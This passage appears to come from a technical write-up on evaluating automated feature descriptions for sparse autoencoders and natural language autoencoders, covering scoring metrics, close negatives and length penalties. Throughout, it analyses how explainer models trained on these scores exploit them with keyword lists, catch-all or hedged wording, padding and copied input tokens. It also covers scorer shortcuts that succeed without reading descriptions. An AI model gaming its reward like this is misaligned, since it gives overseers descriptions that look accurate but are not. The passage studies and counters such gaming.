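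This pattern is what we would expect if training can exploit the reward. More candidates mean stronger selection on the reward, and the measure closest to the reward improves while a more distant one gets worse. The evidence is modest, though, because it covers only three settings on one layer. In a separate experiment on another layer, four runs with different random seeds had standard deviations of about 1 point for generation accuracy and 1.8 for the output score, so noise could account for part of a small trend. Training still improved the output score overall on layer 15 of Llama-3.1-8B, where the first preference round raised it by 5 points and the second raised it further. The descriptions seem to have improved at first, then lost some of that improvement as harder selection favoured stronger activations.

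In their last check, the researchers tested whether dissimilar features got similar descriptions. From 2,000 new features in layer 15 of Llama-3.1-8B, they took the 10% of pairs whose directions in the model are least similar and measured what share had descriptions among the 10% most similar. If descriptions were unrelated to directions, that share would be 10%. For Neuronpedia's standard labels it was 15.92%, worse than chance, which suggests that very different features often got the same stock phrases. It was 6.66% for Claude's labels and 3.74% for SAEExplainer's.

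Large differences between an explainer's descriptions are good evidence that it did not fall back on vague wording. They provide little evidence about whether it wrote keyword lists, because two lists of unrelated tokens are about as different as two descriptions can be. An explainer that wrote only trigger tokens could score very well on this measure and still fail on inputs missing from its lists, such as a river it had not named.

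## Catching hedged and catch-all descriptions

A keyword list covers too little, but an explainer can also raise its simulation score with a description so broad or hedged that it covers much more than the feature's triggers. These catch-all descriptions easily pass the unseen-trigger test, because "geographical terms" fits an obscure river as well as a famous one. Catching them requires text that fits the description but doesn't activate the feature, and most validation sets contain very little of it.

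### Why breadth costs little on random text

Take the river feature again, with 10 active tokens out of 100, and suppose that the 90 inactive tokens come from random text. Given "geographical terms", the simulator marks all 10 river names, including one that it doesn't recognise as a river, and raises one false alarm, perhaps on the name of a country. The score is

(10 × 89 − 1 × 0) / sqrt(11 × 10 × 90 × 89) = 890 / 939 ≈ 0.95

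Given "names of rivers", the simulator misses the river it doesn't recognise. The random text has no lakes or canals that it could mistake for rivers, so it produces no false positives. The score is 810/859 ≈ 0.94, which puts the wrong description slightly ahead.

Now let 30 of the 90 inactive tokens be geographical words other than rivers. "Geographical terms" makes the simulator mark all of them:

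(10 × 60 − 30 × 0) / sqrt(40 × 10 × 90 × 60) = 600 / 1,470 ≈ 0.41

The correct description also loses some of its score because the simulator mistakes four lakes and canals for rivers, but it still scores 0.76. Six false alarms would be enough to lower the broad description's score to that level.

Random excerpts rarely supply those six, just as they rarely contained "2001" for the neuron that responded only to "2000". Even if one excerpt in 50 contains text that a description wrongly covers, you need 149 random excerpts for a 95% chance of including one, so searching for such text directly is much less work.

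### Broad categories, disjunctions and hedges

Catch-all descriptions come in several forms, each of which changes the simulator's predictions differently. The table shows the scores for one example of each form on the two texts above.

| Description | Random text | Text with 30 geographical words |
|---|---|---|
| Names of rivers | 0.94 | 0.76 |
| Geographical terms | 0.95 | 0.41 |
| Names of rivers, or chess terms | 0.94 | 0.76 |
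| Mostly rivers, sometimes other geographical terms | 0.97 | 0.64 |

When a description names a broad category, the simulator predicts full activation on every member of that category, so the score falls with each member in the text whose actual activation is low.

A disjunction joins guesses with "or". Suppose an explainer can't determine whether a feature responds to rivers or to chess. If it picks one, it has an even chance of a high score, but if it names both, it gets the high score either way. If the feature actually responds to rivers, text about lakes won't expose the false half of the description, because it contains no chess. Finding a counterexample requires searching for text that fits the description, rather than text that resembles the river excerpts. The common ending "or other related terms" works more like a broad category, since the simulator has to determine what counts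 as related.

Some features respond to two unrelated things, and a description that names both is correct for them. Scoring each half alone on a large sample helps show whether both belong. If one half, such as "chess terms", matches no active tokens, it should be removed.

Hedges are harder to catch because the correlation doesn't depend on the overall scale of the predictions. If "often activates on names of rivers" makes the simulator predict 6 on every river instead of 10, the score doesn't change. Training on the score therefore doesn't tend to remove "often" or "in various contexts".

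A hedge starts to raise the score when it lowers some predictions more than others. In the last row of the table, the simulator predicts full activation for anything it identifies as a river and half activation for other geographical terms. The unfamiliar river now gets half activation, which raises the score on random text. On the harder text, each false alarm outside the four lakes and canals lowers the score much less than a full-activation one would, so the hedge recovers about two thirds of the gap between "geographical terms" and the correct description.

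Rounding the predictions to yes or no removes this advantage. If half marks count as yes, the hedged description scores 0.41, the same as the broad category. If they count as no, it scores 0.76, but deleting the words after "mostly rivers" would not change that score.

Rounding discards real differences in strength, though. *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* (2026) shows this with 80 synthetic features, each with high, middle and zero levels of activation. It pairs the correct description of each feature with one that swaps the high and middle levels. Both descriptions mark the same texts as active, so a yes-or-no judge has no good basis for preferring the correct one. The paper's own scoring rule, DAME, did 0.42 better than yes-or-no detection on a scale from 0 to 1 that counts ties as half. Rounded scores are best used as a second check alongside the ordinary ones.

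Banning hedging words would be a mistake. McCann (2026), in *Descriptive Collision in Sparse Autoencoder Auto-Interpretability*, reanalysed 722 features that experts had labelled by hand. The experts added notes to 70 of them, and 39 of those notes contain words such as "mostly", "sometimes" or "except", which correct short labels that claim too much. *Multimodal Model Diffing for Feature Discovery and Control* (2026) prompts its explainer to be specific and not to hedge, but then checks the descriptions against random negatives, so the instruction may remove hedging words while broad categories still pass.

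### The "stop" example

EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, described the underlying weakness in July 2024, when it released an open-source pipeline for describing sparse autoencoder features. Its example is a feature that activates on "stop" after "don't" or "won't". The description "the word stop" is too broad, with high recall but low precision, while "the word stop after don't" is too narrow, with high precision but low recall. According to EleutherAI, simulation scoring is biased toward recall, because a simulator could mark "stop" in every context and still reach a high correlation. Every "stop" it marks in the top excerpts does follow one of the two words, and the random excerpts will seldom contain "stop".

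The group tried scores based on simpler tasks that take less compute. In detection, a judge model reads a description and a handful of texts and picks out the texts that activate the feature. EleutherAI took five activating texts from each tenth of the activation range and 20 random inactive ones. Both "the word stop" and the exact description would score well, because the judge can reject nearly all the random texts under either. Detection also doesn't test whether a description predicts where in the text the feature activates, so "texts about quitting" might score well too.

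Fuzzing also tests location, because the judge decides whether the right tokens are marked, as in the test that Heap and colleagues used. For each tenth of the activation range, EleutherAI marked the correct tokens in five texts and randomly chosen inactive tokens in two others. This should count against the description "texts about quitting", which doesn't identify any particular token. It still does little to penalise "the word stop", because a random mark lands on a word like "the" or "house" and almost never on a "stop" that follows "please".

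In practice, fuzzing did worse than that. The researchers found by manual inspection that the judge failed badly on the wrongly marked texts, even though the marks were random, and they suspected the task was too hard for it. They suggested making better negative examples by editing activating text, for instance by replacing the trigger with a synonym or changing its context. Turning "don't stop" into "please stop" would produce a text on which the broad description is wrong, provided one runs the model and confirms that the feature stays inactive.

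EleutherAI's version of generation scoring counts how many of the texts written from a description activate the feature. A writer given "the word stop" may produce "the bus stop", which doesn't activate the feature and so shows that the description is too broad. If the writer happens to produce "don't stop" every time, the broad description passes, and the test doesn't show that "won't" is also a trigger. When EleutherAI tried this on 300 descriptions, a significant share failed to yield activating sentences. Later, He and colleagues found that a "web development" label also produced no activation.

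EleutherAI concluded that detection and fuzzing share the bias toward recall, because random counterexamples are a weak test of precision. Its library, now called Delphi, still scores descriptions with both. *Automating interpretability with agents 2* reports a manual check of Delphi's descriptions of the first 50 features in a Gemma-2 autoencoder, which found faults in 38%. The faults include factual errors and unreadable text as well as wrong breadth, so at most 38% of the descriptions were too broad or too narrow.

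### High scores without reading the description

If a scorer can find the answers without the description, making the description vaguer won't lower the score. Chen (2026), in *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them*, looked for such shortcuts in fuzzing results that Neuronpedia had stored for 500 random features of GPT-2 small. The activating texts were mostly short windows centred on the strongest activation, so their marks nearly always included the middle token, while the random marks in the inactive texts almost never did. A rule that answers yes whenever the middle token is marked reached a balanced accuracy (the average of the accuracies on activating and inactive texts) of 0.979, compared with 0.838 for the language models that had judged the texts.

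Neuronpedia hadn't stored the marks, so Chen rebuilt them from the pipeline's code. If the negatives' marks were placed at random instead, the rule would still score 0.880. Nothing suggests that the judges used the shortcut, but only 16 texts per judge could have revealed it. The risk grows if someone also trains the scorer. A small model Chen trained without any descriptions reached 83% of the score of the same model trained with them.

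Simulation sets have their own shortcut, which favours descriptions of a topic. Suppose a set has five top excerpts and five random ones, each 10 tokens long, with two active tokens in each top excerpt and none in the random ones. The description "texts about geography" leads the simulator to mark all 50 tokens in the top excerpts and no others. That gives 10 true positives, 40 false positives and 50 true negatives, for a score of 500/1,500 ≈ 0.33, though the description doesn't indicate which tokens matter.

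On real scoring sets, a simulator could outscore GPT-4 without locating a single active token. Chen took 400 neurons from OpenAI's 2023 release and computed what a predictor would score if it knew each excerpt's average activation but nothing about individual tokens. This predictor averaged 0.288, while GPT-4's simulator had averaged 0.160. No real simulator gets those average activations, so the comparison doesn't show that GPT-4 relied on topics.

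The remedy is to subtract each excerpt's mean from both the predictions and the activations before computing the correlation. The predictions from "texts about geography" then have no variation left, so their correlation should count as zero. The adjustment doesn't help with "geographical terms", which picks out the right tokens inside the top excerpts and fails only on other text.

### Which metrics notice a change in breadth

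*Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (Oikarinen, Yan and Weng, 2025) tests the metrics themselves. It starts with a neuron that activates on pets and six images: two dogs, a cat, a bear, a monkey and a flamingo. Recall is 1 for both "pet" and "animal", so a description that is too broad scores as well as the correct one. Descriptions that are too narrow get full marks on precision, which is 1 for "dog" and "cat" as well as "pet".

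Their Missing Labels Test generalises the "dog" case. It takes the correct labels for a concept, removes a random half, and checks whether the score falls by more than 0.001. The Extra Labels Test covers the "animal" case by adding labels to random inputs until the concept has twice as many. A metric passes if its score falls for more than 90% of neurons in both tests, on real neurons and on idealised ones that match a concept perfectly. The table gives the results for real neurons, averaged over vision and language models.

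| Metric | Notices missing labels | Notices extra labels | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correlation, inputs sampled uniformly | 99.4% | 99.9% | Passes |
| Correlation, top and random inputs | 87.8% | 60.3% | Favours broad descriptions |
| F1 | 93.7% | 99.8% | Passes |
| Area under the precision-recall curve | 95.6% | 99.5% | Passes |
| Recall | 98.7% | 0.0% | Favours broad descriptions |
| Balanced accuracy | 98.7% | 53.7% | Favours broad descriptions |
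| Area under the ROC curve | 95.0% | 59.2% | Favours broad descriptions |
| Precision | 45.7% | 99.8% | Favours narrow descriptions |
| Mean activation difference | 59.8% | 99.3% | Favours narrow descriptions |

The problem is therefore the sampling, not correlation itself. For the second row, Oikarinen and colleagues drew 25 inputs from the top 0.2% and 25 at random. When a concept is rare, 25 random inputs will seldom include one that a broader description wrongly covers.

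The choice of sample also mattered when the researchers scored correct and incorrect descriptions of neurons whose function they knew. They measured how consistently each metric ranked the correct descriptions higher, with about 0 for random guessing and 1 for perfect ranking. The correlation metric averaged 0.88 with uniform sampling and 0.66 with top and random inputs.

The researchers got essentially the same result when they repeated the test with real broader categories instead of randomly added labels. They did this because random labels may not resemble a real broad description, such as calling a river a geographical term, which covers related things.

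Balanced accuracy is a common metric, but it barely penalizes broad descriptions of rare features. Neuronpedia uses it for its *eleuther_fuzz* score, and EleutherAI used it for detection and fuzzing. Suppose a feature is active on 10 tokens in 10,000, and a broad description marks those 10 and 10 others. Half the marks are wrong, and the correlation drops from 1 to 0.71. Balanced accuracy drops only from 1 to 0.9995, because 10 false alarms among 9,990 inactive tokens hardly change the accuracy on inactive tokens, which makes up half of the average. Oikarinen and colleagues found that extra labels worsened the scores on every metric they tried except recall when features were active in more than 10% of inputs, but sparse autoencoder features are usually far rarer than that.

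Scores based on generated text tend to reward narrow descriptions, while simulation scores on top and random excerpts tend to reward broad ones. Generation scores compare texts written from the description with ordinary texts, and treat the ordinary ones as lacking the concept even when some contain it. To cope with those missing labels, researchers tend to choose metrics that can't detect when a description is too narrow. Oikarinen and colleagues suggest combining a precision estimate from generated text with a recall estimate from natural text, as Huang and colleagues did in 2023. An explainer would then have to do well on both precision and recall.

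### Finding close negatives

Uniform sampling makes the correlation sensitive to a description's breadth again, but it takes a lot of compute for a feature that activates on one token in 100,000. A million tokens would contain only 10 active ones, and the simulator would have to process the full million for every candidate description. Close negatives, texts that resemble activating text but don't activate the feature, focus the test on cases where a broad description is likely to fail.

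Ma, Pfrommer and Sojoudi (2025), in *Revising and Falsifying Sparse Autoencoder Feature Explanations*, argue that automatic descriptions tend to be too broad and to ignore features with several meanings. They select negative sentences by similarity instead of at random, and report that these are more effective at falsifying descriptions. For the river feature, "The lake flooded two villages" would be a much better test than a sentence about tax law. They also report that this evaluation exposes biases in existing interpretability methods. In the river example, "geographical terms" falls 0.05 short of a perfect score on random text and 0.59 short on the harder text, which shows how large such a bias could be.

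They also change what the explainer writes. Descriptions are split into structured components, and a tree-based procedure refines them over several rounds. Both changes improved the descriptions in their tests. The format probably helps most with features that have two meanings. An explainer limited to a single phrase has to leave one meaning out or find a category wide enough for both, and a category that covered both rivers and chess would be almost meaningless. Separate components can be specific, and a reviewer can test each one alone, which also exposes the false half of a disjunction.

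In the hand-labelled collection, 101 features have the label "plural nouns", and 82% of features share their label with at least one other. An ordinary detection score can't reveal this, since it only checks whether the description predicts one feature's activity. McCann proposes a discrimination score that takes its negative examples from other features. For a feature f, the method finds the k features that activate on the most similar sets of texts. For each neighbour g, it draws one text that activates f but not g and one that activates g but not f. The score is the share of pairs in which the judge, reading only f's description, rates f's text as more likely to activate the feature. "Plural nouns" would score about 0.5 against a neighbour that also responds to plural nouns. With 8 neighbours and 4 pairs each, McCann estimates that this takes roughly 32 times as much computation as a single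 detection score.

The figure of 101 overstates the problem somewhat. Those features come from two models and 18 layers, and two layers may each have a feature that responds to plural nouns, so the same description can be accurate for both. McCann's lower-compute proposal divides a detection score by the number of features with the same label, which would penalize accurate labels that features share. If this score were used as a reward, the explainer could also cheat easily by adding a different arbitrary word to each description to make it unique. The discrimination score is safer because an arbitrary word doesn't help the judge tell two texts apart.

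An even easier check is to swap descriptions between features at random. A catch-all description would keep much of its score on features it wasn't written for. Chen did this for 49 features with a commercial scoring model called Jev, and the average score fell from 0.331 to 0.013, so descriptions that fit almost anything can't have been common in that set. A random swap won't catch "geographical terms", though, because few other features will involve geography.

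Neighbouring features and similar sentences only help if the right text already exists, but a language model can write new text. *Falsifying Sparse Autoencoder Reasoning Features in Language Models* (Ma, Liang and colleagues, 2026) uses one to construct counterexamples, both texts that should leave a feature inactive but activate it and texts that should activate it but don't. For a broad description, it is useful to ask the model for varied texts that fit the description. When Huang and colleagues generated such texts, the neurons stayed inactive on 36% of them, and each of those could serve as a close negative.

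### Building the validation set

A workable set needs activating texts from the whole activation range, random texts, and close negatives. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (Delisle and Tan, 2026) uses activating examples from each quarter of the range, 50 random inactive texts, and up to 50 harder negatives that activate a similar feature. The table adapts this mix to catch disjunctions as well, and its numbers are a starting point for one feature.

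| Part of the set | Texts | What a poor result suggests |
|---|---|---|
| Activating texts, 10 from each quarter of the range | 40 | The description is too narrow |
| Random inactive texts | 50 | The description fits almost anything |
| Inactive texts that resemble the activating ones | 25 | The category is too broad |
| Inactive texts that fit the description | 25 | Part of a disjunction is false, or the category is too broad |

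The activating texts should cover the whole range of activation strengths, because the texts with the strongest activations are often the most alike. EleutherAI found that explainers shown only top examples wrote narrow descriptions, while those shown examples from the full range wrote descriptions that still fit weaker activations. A poor result in the lowest quarter alone is weaker evidence against a description, since weak activations tend to have less to do with what the feature represents.

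Inactive texts that resemble the activating ones can be found by converting a large sample of sentences into embeddings, which are lists of numbers that place sentences with similar meanings close together, and taking the nearest sentences that leave the feature inactive. Texts that activate a neighbouring feature are also useful. Inactive texts that fit the description need more care, because they depend on its wording. If each candidate description has its own inactive texts, the scores in a best-of-k selection are no longer comparable, and van der Ben and colleagues found that the choice of excerpts can matter more than anything else. It is better to write a few texts from each candidate, pool the inactive ones, and score all candidates on that pool.

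Evaluators should run the model under study on every text before calling it a negative. If the river feature activates weakly on lakes, a lake sentence is a weak positive, and treating it as a negative would lower the score of an accurate description. Evaluators can keep the real activation values or leave out the weakly active texts. They should also include the special token that marks the beginning of a sequence if the autoencoder was trained with it. When Chen recomputed activations on Neuronpedia's excerpts, the median correlation with the stored values was 0.978 when that token was included and 0.082 when it was not.

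Chen's other findings lead to some simple precautions. Evaluators can cut the excerpts at random points so that the peak isn't always in the middle. In fuzzing, they can copy the number and positions of the marks in activating texts when marking the negatives. They can also keep excerpts shown to the explainer out of the test set. Delphi doesn't do this, so 10 of its 50 activating test examples for every feature were already shown to the explainer.

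The share of close negatives is a harder choice, because too many of them will lower the scores of descriptions that are correctly broad. Suppose a feature responds to place names of every kind, and a text has 90 inactive tokens and 10 active ones, six of which are countries. With random negatives, "place names" scores 0.95 if it causes one false alarm, while "names of countries" scores 0.76 because it catches only six of the active tokens. If the inactive tokens are instead full of people called Washington, Lincoln and Houston, and the simulator mistakes seven of them for places, "place names" drops to 0.74. "Names of countries" causes no false alarms and stays at 0.76. An explainer trained on this set would learn to narrow a description that was already right.

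Weighting each text by how common its kind is in ordinary writing doesn't solve this. If close negatives make up half of the inactive texts in the set but only one in 200 in ordinary writing, each one would count about 1/200 as much as a random text, and broad descriptions would again receive almost no penalty. It is safer to report the false alarms on random texts and on close negatives separately, next to the share of activating texts the description catches.

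A training reward still has to be a single number, so one must decide how much weight to give close negatives. One can choose this weight by testing artificial features whose correct descriptions are known. A short program can act as a feature that activates on every place name, on river names only, or on "stop" after "don't" and "won't". For each feature, one can score the correct description, a narrower one and a broader one while raising the weight. The weight is too low as long as "geographical terms" scores higher than "names of rivers" on the river feature, and too high once "names of countries" scores higher than "place names" on the feature for all places.

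## Putting a price on length

Close negatives lower the score of a description that covers too much, but they don't keep descriptions short. If the score doesn't penalize length, an explainer can add every clause that might raise it, and the reader has to find the phrase that matters in a paragraph of guesses.

### Why descriptions grow

The list of eight rivers scores 0.88 on its validation text. Adding a ninth name that catches one of the two remaining triggers raises the score to 0.94, while adding a name that causes one false alarm lowers it to 0.83. A name that never appears in the text changes nothing, because the simulator can't match it to anything. A guess raises the score on average if it is more likely to catch a trigger than to cause a false alarm, even if both are improbable. A name with a 10% chance of catching a trigger and no chance of a false alarm raises the expected score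 by about 0.006, so an explainer with no length penalty should include it.

A model trained to recognise emotions rather than write explanations had the same incentive and did much the same. *AffectGPT-RL* (Lian, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) trains a model to watch a video and name the emotions of the people in it, using any words. The reward ignored synonyms, so extra words carried no penalty and each one might match a correct label. After reinforcement learning, the model wrote long lists of emotion words.

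The training method can also encourage length. Some versions of reinforcement learning divide each output's credit by its number of tokens. A poor description of 10 tokens with a credit of −1 then gets −0.1 per token, while an equally poor one of 100 tokens gets only −0.01, so training discourages long poor descriptions less than short ones. *Why is AI-generated language so hard to understand?* (Clark, Martin and Mahowald, 2026) avoids this by dividing every output's credit by the same constant instead of by its length.

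### Information and filler

Deleting one clause at a time and scoring what remains shows which clauses carry information for the simulator. If the score doesn't drop, the deleted clause is filler or repeats something said elsewhere. Two clauses that name the same trigger will each look useless when deleted alone, so it is better to remove the least useful clause, rescore, and continue from the shortened text.

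Much of the text in a natural language autoencoder (NLA) description seems to matter little to the score. A typical description has three paragraphs, the last of which discusses the final token of the input. *some observations about nla explanations* reports an impression that this last paragraph matters most for reconstruction. The researchers who started an NLA on implausible claims tested something close to this by keeping only the last paragraph of each warm-start description. The NLA warm-started on these shortened descriptions reached a fraction of variance explained (FVE) of 0.67, compared with 0.70 for the standard one, even though it trained for fewer steps.

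The paragraph about the final token is often the most useful one to the reconstructor but the least useful to a person, who can simply look the token up. *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* tracked several measures of usefulness over 500 training steps, with descriptions capped at 150 tokens. Two of them, whether descriptions mention a plausible method for a maths problem and whether they reveal the period in which a book was written, improved early and then declined while reconstruction kept improving. The paper suggests that training may replace such information with text that helps the reconstructor more. A length penalty could make this worse, because it removes whatever contributes least to the reward.

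Conversely, text that looks like filler to a person can help the reconstructor. In *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, Lek, Xia and colleagues (2026) had a judge model count writing defects, including unclear wording, contradictions, repetition and filler, in NLA descriptions of up to 150 tokens. As reconstruction improved over training on three models, the count rose by 0.71 to 1.00 defects per description. The count doesn't separate filler from the other defects, so we can't tell from it how much of the increase was padding. But the increase shows that a 150-token limit is not enough to keep the writing clean.

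### Charging for each token

The simplest price is a fixed deduction per token:

reward = score − λ × tokens

Suppose each river name takes 3 tokens, including the comma, and the concept, written as a short sentence, takes 8. The eight-name list has 24 tokens and scores 0.88, while the concept scores 0.76. Before rounding, the list scores 0.1215 higher, but it uses 16 more tokens, so the concept scores higher after the length penalty only if λ exceeds 0.1215/16, or about 0.0076.

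That threshold rises if the explainer can complete the list. The ninth name adds 0.059 to the score and uses 3 tokens, so including it raises the score after the length penalty until λ reaches about 0.02. The tenth adds nearly as much.

| Description | Tokens | λ = 0 | λ = 0.005 | λ = 0.01 | λ = 0.02 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eight names | 24 | 0.88 | 0.76 | 0.64 | 0.40 |
| Nine names | 27 | 0.94 | 0.81 | 0.67 | 0.40 |
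| Ten names | 30 | 1.00 | 0.85 | 0.70 | 0.40 |
| Concept | 8 | 0.76 | 0.72 | 0.68 | 0.60 |

At λ = 0.01, the concept beats the lists of eight and nine names but loses to the full list of ten. It beats all three once λ reaches about 0.0108.

A λ that high can remove correct detail from other descriptions. One example is the feature that activates on "stop" after "don't" or "won't". In a text of 100 tokens with ten active cases and one "stop" in another context, "the word stop" scores about 0.95 and the full description scores 1. The words "after don't or won't" take about 6 tokens, because many models split each contraction in two, so they add 0.0086 to the score per token. With any λ above that, the shorter description scores higher after the length penalty, even though it is too broad. A λ of 0.008 would remove the eight-name list and keep the qualifier, but no λ can remove the ten-name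 list without also removing the qualifier.

If the text contains three close negatives (inactive cases of "stop") instead of one, the description "the word stop" scores only 0.86, and the qualifier adds 0.023 to the score per token. Any λ between 0.0108 and 0.023 then works for both features. One should therefore add close negatives before setting λ, because otherwise the penalty will favour short catch-all descriptions, whose scores random text barely lowers.

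Another way to set λ is to choose the minimum amount a clause must add to the score. Average gains below roughly 0.04 may come only from phrasing or selection, so one could require a 10-token clause to raise the score by at least 0.04, which gives λ = 0.004. That would remove the guess with a 10% chance of catching a trigger, which adds only 0.002 per token, but it would not remove the river list. For lists, scoring on unseen triggers works much better and needs no length penalty.

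The thresholds are also less sharp in training than in the table. If the reward includes a KL penalty with weight β, the best explainer still writes both descriptions, in proportions that depend on the reference model. Clark and colleagues derive the shift for two outputs that do equally well but differ by Δ tokens:

log odds of the short one = log odds in the reference model + λΔ/β

When the scores differ too, the last term becomes the difference in penalised reward divided by β. With β = 0.04 and no length penalty, training multiplies the odds of the eight-name list over the concept by about 21. Raising λ to 0.01 makes the reward favour the concept, but training then multiplies the odds of the concept over the list by only 2.6. If the warm start made lists ten times as common as concepts, lists would still outnumber concepts after training.

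### Length penalties on Qwen3-8B

In 2026 a researcher who publishes as syvb trained several NLAs on the open model Qwen3-8B and released them as *NLA length penalty*. All of them were trained from the same warm-started model, with different values of λ.

| λ per token | Effect on length | Effect on FVE |
|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 28% shorter | +0.007 |
| 0.002 | About 40% shorter | −0.015 |
| 0.03 | Usually a few words, sometimes none | Below the warm start |

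The gain of 0.007 is too small to count as an improvement, but it suggests that more than a quarter of the text was dispensable. The loss at λ = 0.002 is small too. Suppose that descriptions had 100 tokens, the reward was the negative squared distance, and the average squared distance of activations from their mean was 0.8. Losing 0.015 of FVE would then lower the reward by 0.012, or 0.0003 for each of the 40 tokens removed. The length penalty was 0.002 per token, nearly seven times as large.

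It is unclear how much of the reduction in length came from leaving things out and how much from terser wording. Experiments by Clark and colleagues suggest that a length penalty can change wording a lot. They trained a small model to turn structured descriptions of events into English sentences while penalizing length. The model could correctly write "the book that the professor wrote" or drop "that". Without a KL penalty, every length-penalty weight λ above zero led it to choose the short form more than 98% of the time in the two constructions with an optional "that". It also dropped "that" in phrases missing from the training data, such as "so that". People use both forms and choose by context, so the length penalty made the model's writing less like theirs. A length penalty may also make an explainer's writing harder to read, even if the explainer keeps all its content.

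Under the largest length penalty, the descriptions shrank to mostly the final words of the input, or just the final token. This token copying helps reconstruction because the last few words determine much of an activation. In *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, a reconstructor that received only the last 12 tokens of the input, with no description, reached an FVE of 0.64. In the same paper, an NLA trained to read activations from 12 consecutive positions copied runs of 11.2 tokens on average, compared with 2.8 for the standard NLA, and reached an FVE of about 0.8. A heavily penalised NLA may therefore reconstruct fairly well only by repeating text the reader can already see, so its score doesn't show that it has found a concise description.

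syvb ran each setting for only 250 steps, and at the two smaller penalties the descriptions were still getting shorter at the end, so longer training would probably save more tokens. Smaller tests that continued training on Anthropic's released NLAs gave similar results at two penalty values, and the shortened descriptions looked like cut-down versions of the originals. Part of what the length penalty removed may have been there only to satisfy the KL penalty, which favours the warm-start style.

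These values of λ don't carry over to a simulation score. The NLA reward in *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* runs from −4 to 0, while a correlation runs from −1 to 1, and a token adds a different amount to each. In the river example, λ = 0.002 takes 0.05 off the eight-name list and 0.02 off the concept, which leaves the list well ahead. At λ = 0.03, which reduced NLA descriptions to a few copied words, the eight-token concept still has a reward of 0.52, and no list of names exceeds 0.26. The reasoning about how much a clause must add to the score can carry over. If each 10-token clause from an NLA must add at least 0.01 of FVE, and the average squared distance is again 0.8, λ is 0.0008.

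Even with a fixed λ, the effect of the length penalty can vary within one training run. Many reinforcement learning setups compare several descriptions of the same feature, subtract the group's average reward from each reward, and divide by the group's standard deviation. Suppose four descriptions all score 0.76, two with 8 tokens and two with 10. At λ = 0.001 their rewards differ by only 0.002, but after the division the shorter pair gets +1 and the longer pair −1. In another group, where all four descriptions have the same length but two score 0.88 and two score 0.76, the results are also +1 and −1, so a two-token difference counts as much as a 0.12 difference in score. Clark and colleagues therefore subtract the average but skip the division.

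### What happened to the Carthage sentence

An explainer may drop useless text even without a penalty per token. In the summer of 2026, the researchers who had started an NLA on implausible claims added the sentence "Furthermore, I think that Carthage must be destroyed" to every warm-start description. After the warm start, the explainer reliably ended its descriptions with it. Reinforcement learning then removed it from every description within 100 steps, about an eighth of the run.

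In a second version, the researchers asked Claude to express a love of Carthage within its descriptions, for instance by comparing a list to the city's merchant networks. Such remarks are harder to cut than a separate sentence, but only 9% of descriptions mentioned Carthage after 100 steps, and 0.6% after 200. At the end, 2 of 1,000 descriptions mentioned it, one of them about Carthage College, and neither expressed affection.

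The researchers attribute the result to the 150-token cap. A sentence identical for every activation can't help the reconstructor tell activations apart, and under a cap it takes up space that more useful text could fill. This seems right, especially since the KL penalty should have favoured keeping a sentence that the warm-started explainer always wrote. However, they did not run the experiment without a cap, so they can't say how quickly the sentence would have disappeared otherwise.

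The result applies only to text that carries no information about the activation. A repeated quotation from the input varies with the activation, so it may remain, which could be why Lek and colleagues found more writing defects under the same limit. False statements can also remain, as they did in the team's experiment with implausible claims.

### Choosing a limit

A hard cap is the easiest limit to use, and it doesn't depend on the scale of the reward. However, it has to be tight enough to matter. A cap of 150 tokens forces the explainer to choose what to include in an NLA description, but a description of a single feature could fit both the river list and the Carthage sentence. A cap of 20 tokens would allow six names, which score 0.758, just below the concept's 0.763. One more token would allow a seventh name and raise the list's score to 0.82, above the concept's. A cap this tight would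 also leave little room to describe a feature that really has two meanings. A cap is therefore best as a backstop, set a little above the longest description one would accept. It may also cut sentences off midway, so one should check how many descriptions end at exactly the limit.

A linear penalty is more suitable when features need different amounts of text. The explainer can use a second clause for a feature with two meanings and only three words for one that responds to a single token. The drawbacks are that λ has to be tuned and that an explainer penalized too early may learn to be brief before it learns to be right. *Shorten After You're Right*, which is about models that reason before answering, applies its penalty only to correct answers, only once accuracy is improving steadily, and only beyond a tolerated length. In one setting this shortened responses by 40%. For an explainer,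 one could wait until the simulation score is improving steadily, exempt the first 15 tokens, and penalize only descriptions that score close to the best in their group.

Lian and colleagues multiply the reward by a factor instead of subtracting from it. If the correct answer has 3 emotion words and the model gives 6, the three factors they tested are 0.25, 0.50 and 0.61. All three stopped the overlong lists and lowered performance by 0.3 to 0.8 points from 68.39, but the strictest made the reward deteriorate during training. Using a factor removes the need to choose λ in units of the reward, but it requires a target length, which a new feature doesn't have. It also fails for an NLA because the reward there is negative, so multiplying it by 0.5 would increase it and reward the explainer for writing too much.

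Another method, nested prefixes, scores descriptions that are cut off at a random point. The idea comes from *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025), which trains nested sets of features so that the smaller sets must reconstruct activations without the larger ones. syvb applied it to text in *NLA v3*, an online demonstration for Qwen2.5-7B. Training cut each description at a random length from 1 to 120 tokens, so the first token always counted, the 61st counted half the time and the 120th almost never did. The explainer learned to put what mattered most first. The demonstration shows the FVE for the first line alone, then for the first two lines, and so on.

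Nested prefixes can reverse the ranking in the river example. At full length, the eight-name list scores 0.88, and the concept followed by the one river that the simulator fails to recognise scores 0.83. When both are cut at every length from 1 to 24 tokens, and the concept counts as 0 until its sentence is complete, the concept with its exception averages 0.58 and the list averages 0.55. The margin is small, but the order is useful because the reader gets the rule before the exception. Nested prefixes are a good choice when people will read descriptions at different levels of detail. In an NLA, the final token may still come first, because it helps the reconstructor most.

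Two explainers need to be compared at matched length whenever their descriptions differ in length, though this comparison doesn't change training. Clark and colleagues faced a similar problem because long sentences allow longer grammatical dependencies. They sorted sentences into bins by length, averaged within each bin, and combined the averages using the same weights for every model. The table applies this method to two invented explainers.

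| | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Share of short descriptions (up to 15 tokens) | 80% | 20% |
| Average score of short descriptions | 0.61 | 0.60 |
| Average score of long descriptions | 0.74 | 0.75 |
| Overall average | 0.64 | 0.72 |
| Average with equal weights | 0.675 | 0.675 |

The overall average rises by 0.08, twice the threshold below which a gain could come from phrasing alone, but descriptions of the same length score no better than before. The average rises only because the trained explainer writes long descriptions more often.

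Length bins can mislead if the two explainers' long descriptions belong to different kinds of features. A safer method is to sample several descriptions of the same feature from each explainer and compare those of similar length. If one explainer no longer writes short descriptions, one can ask both for a description of at most 15 tokens. A trained explainer that has found better concepts should still score higher.

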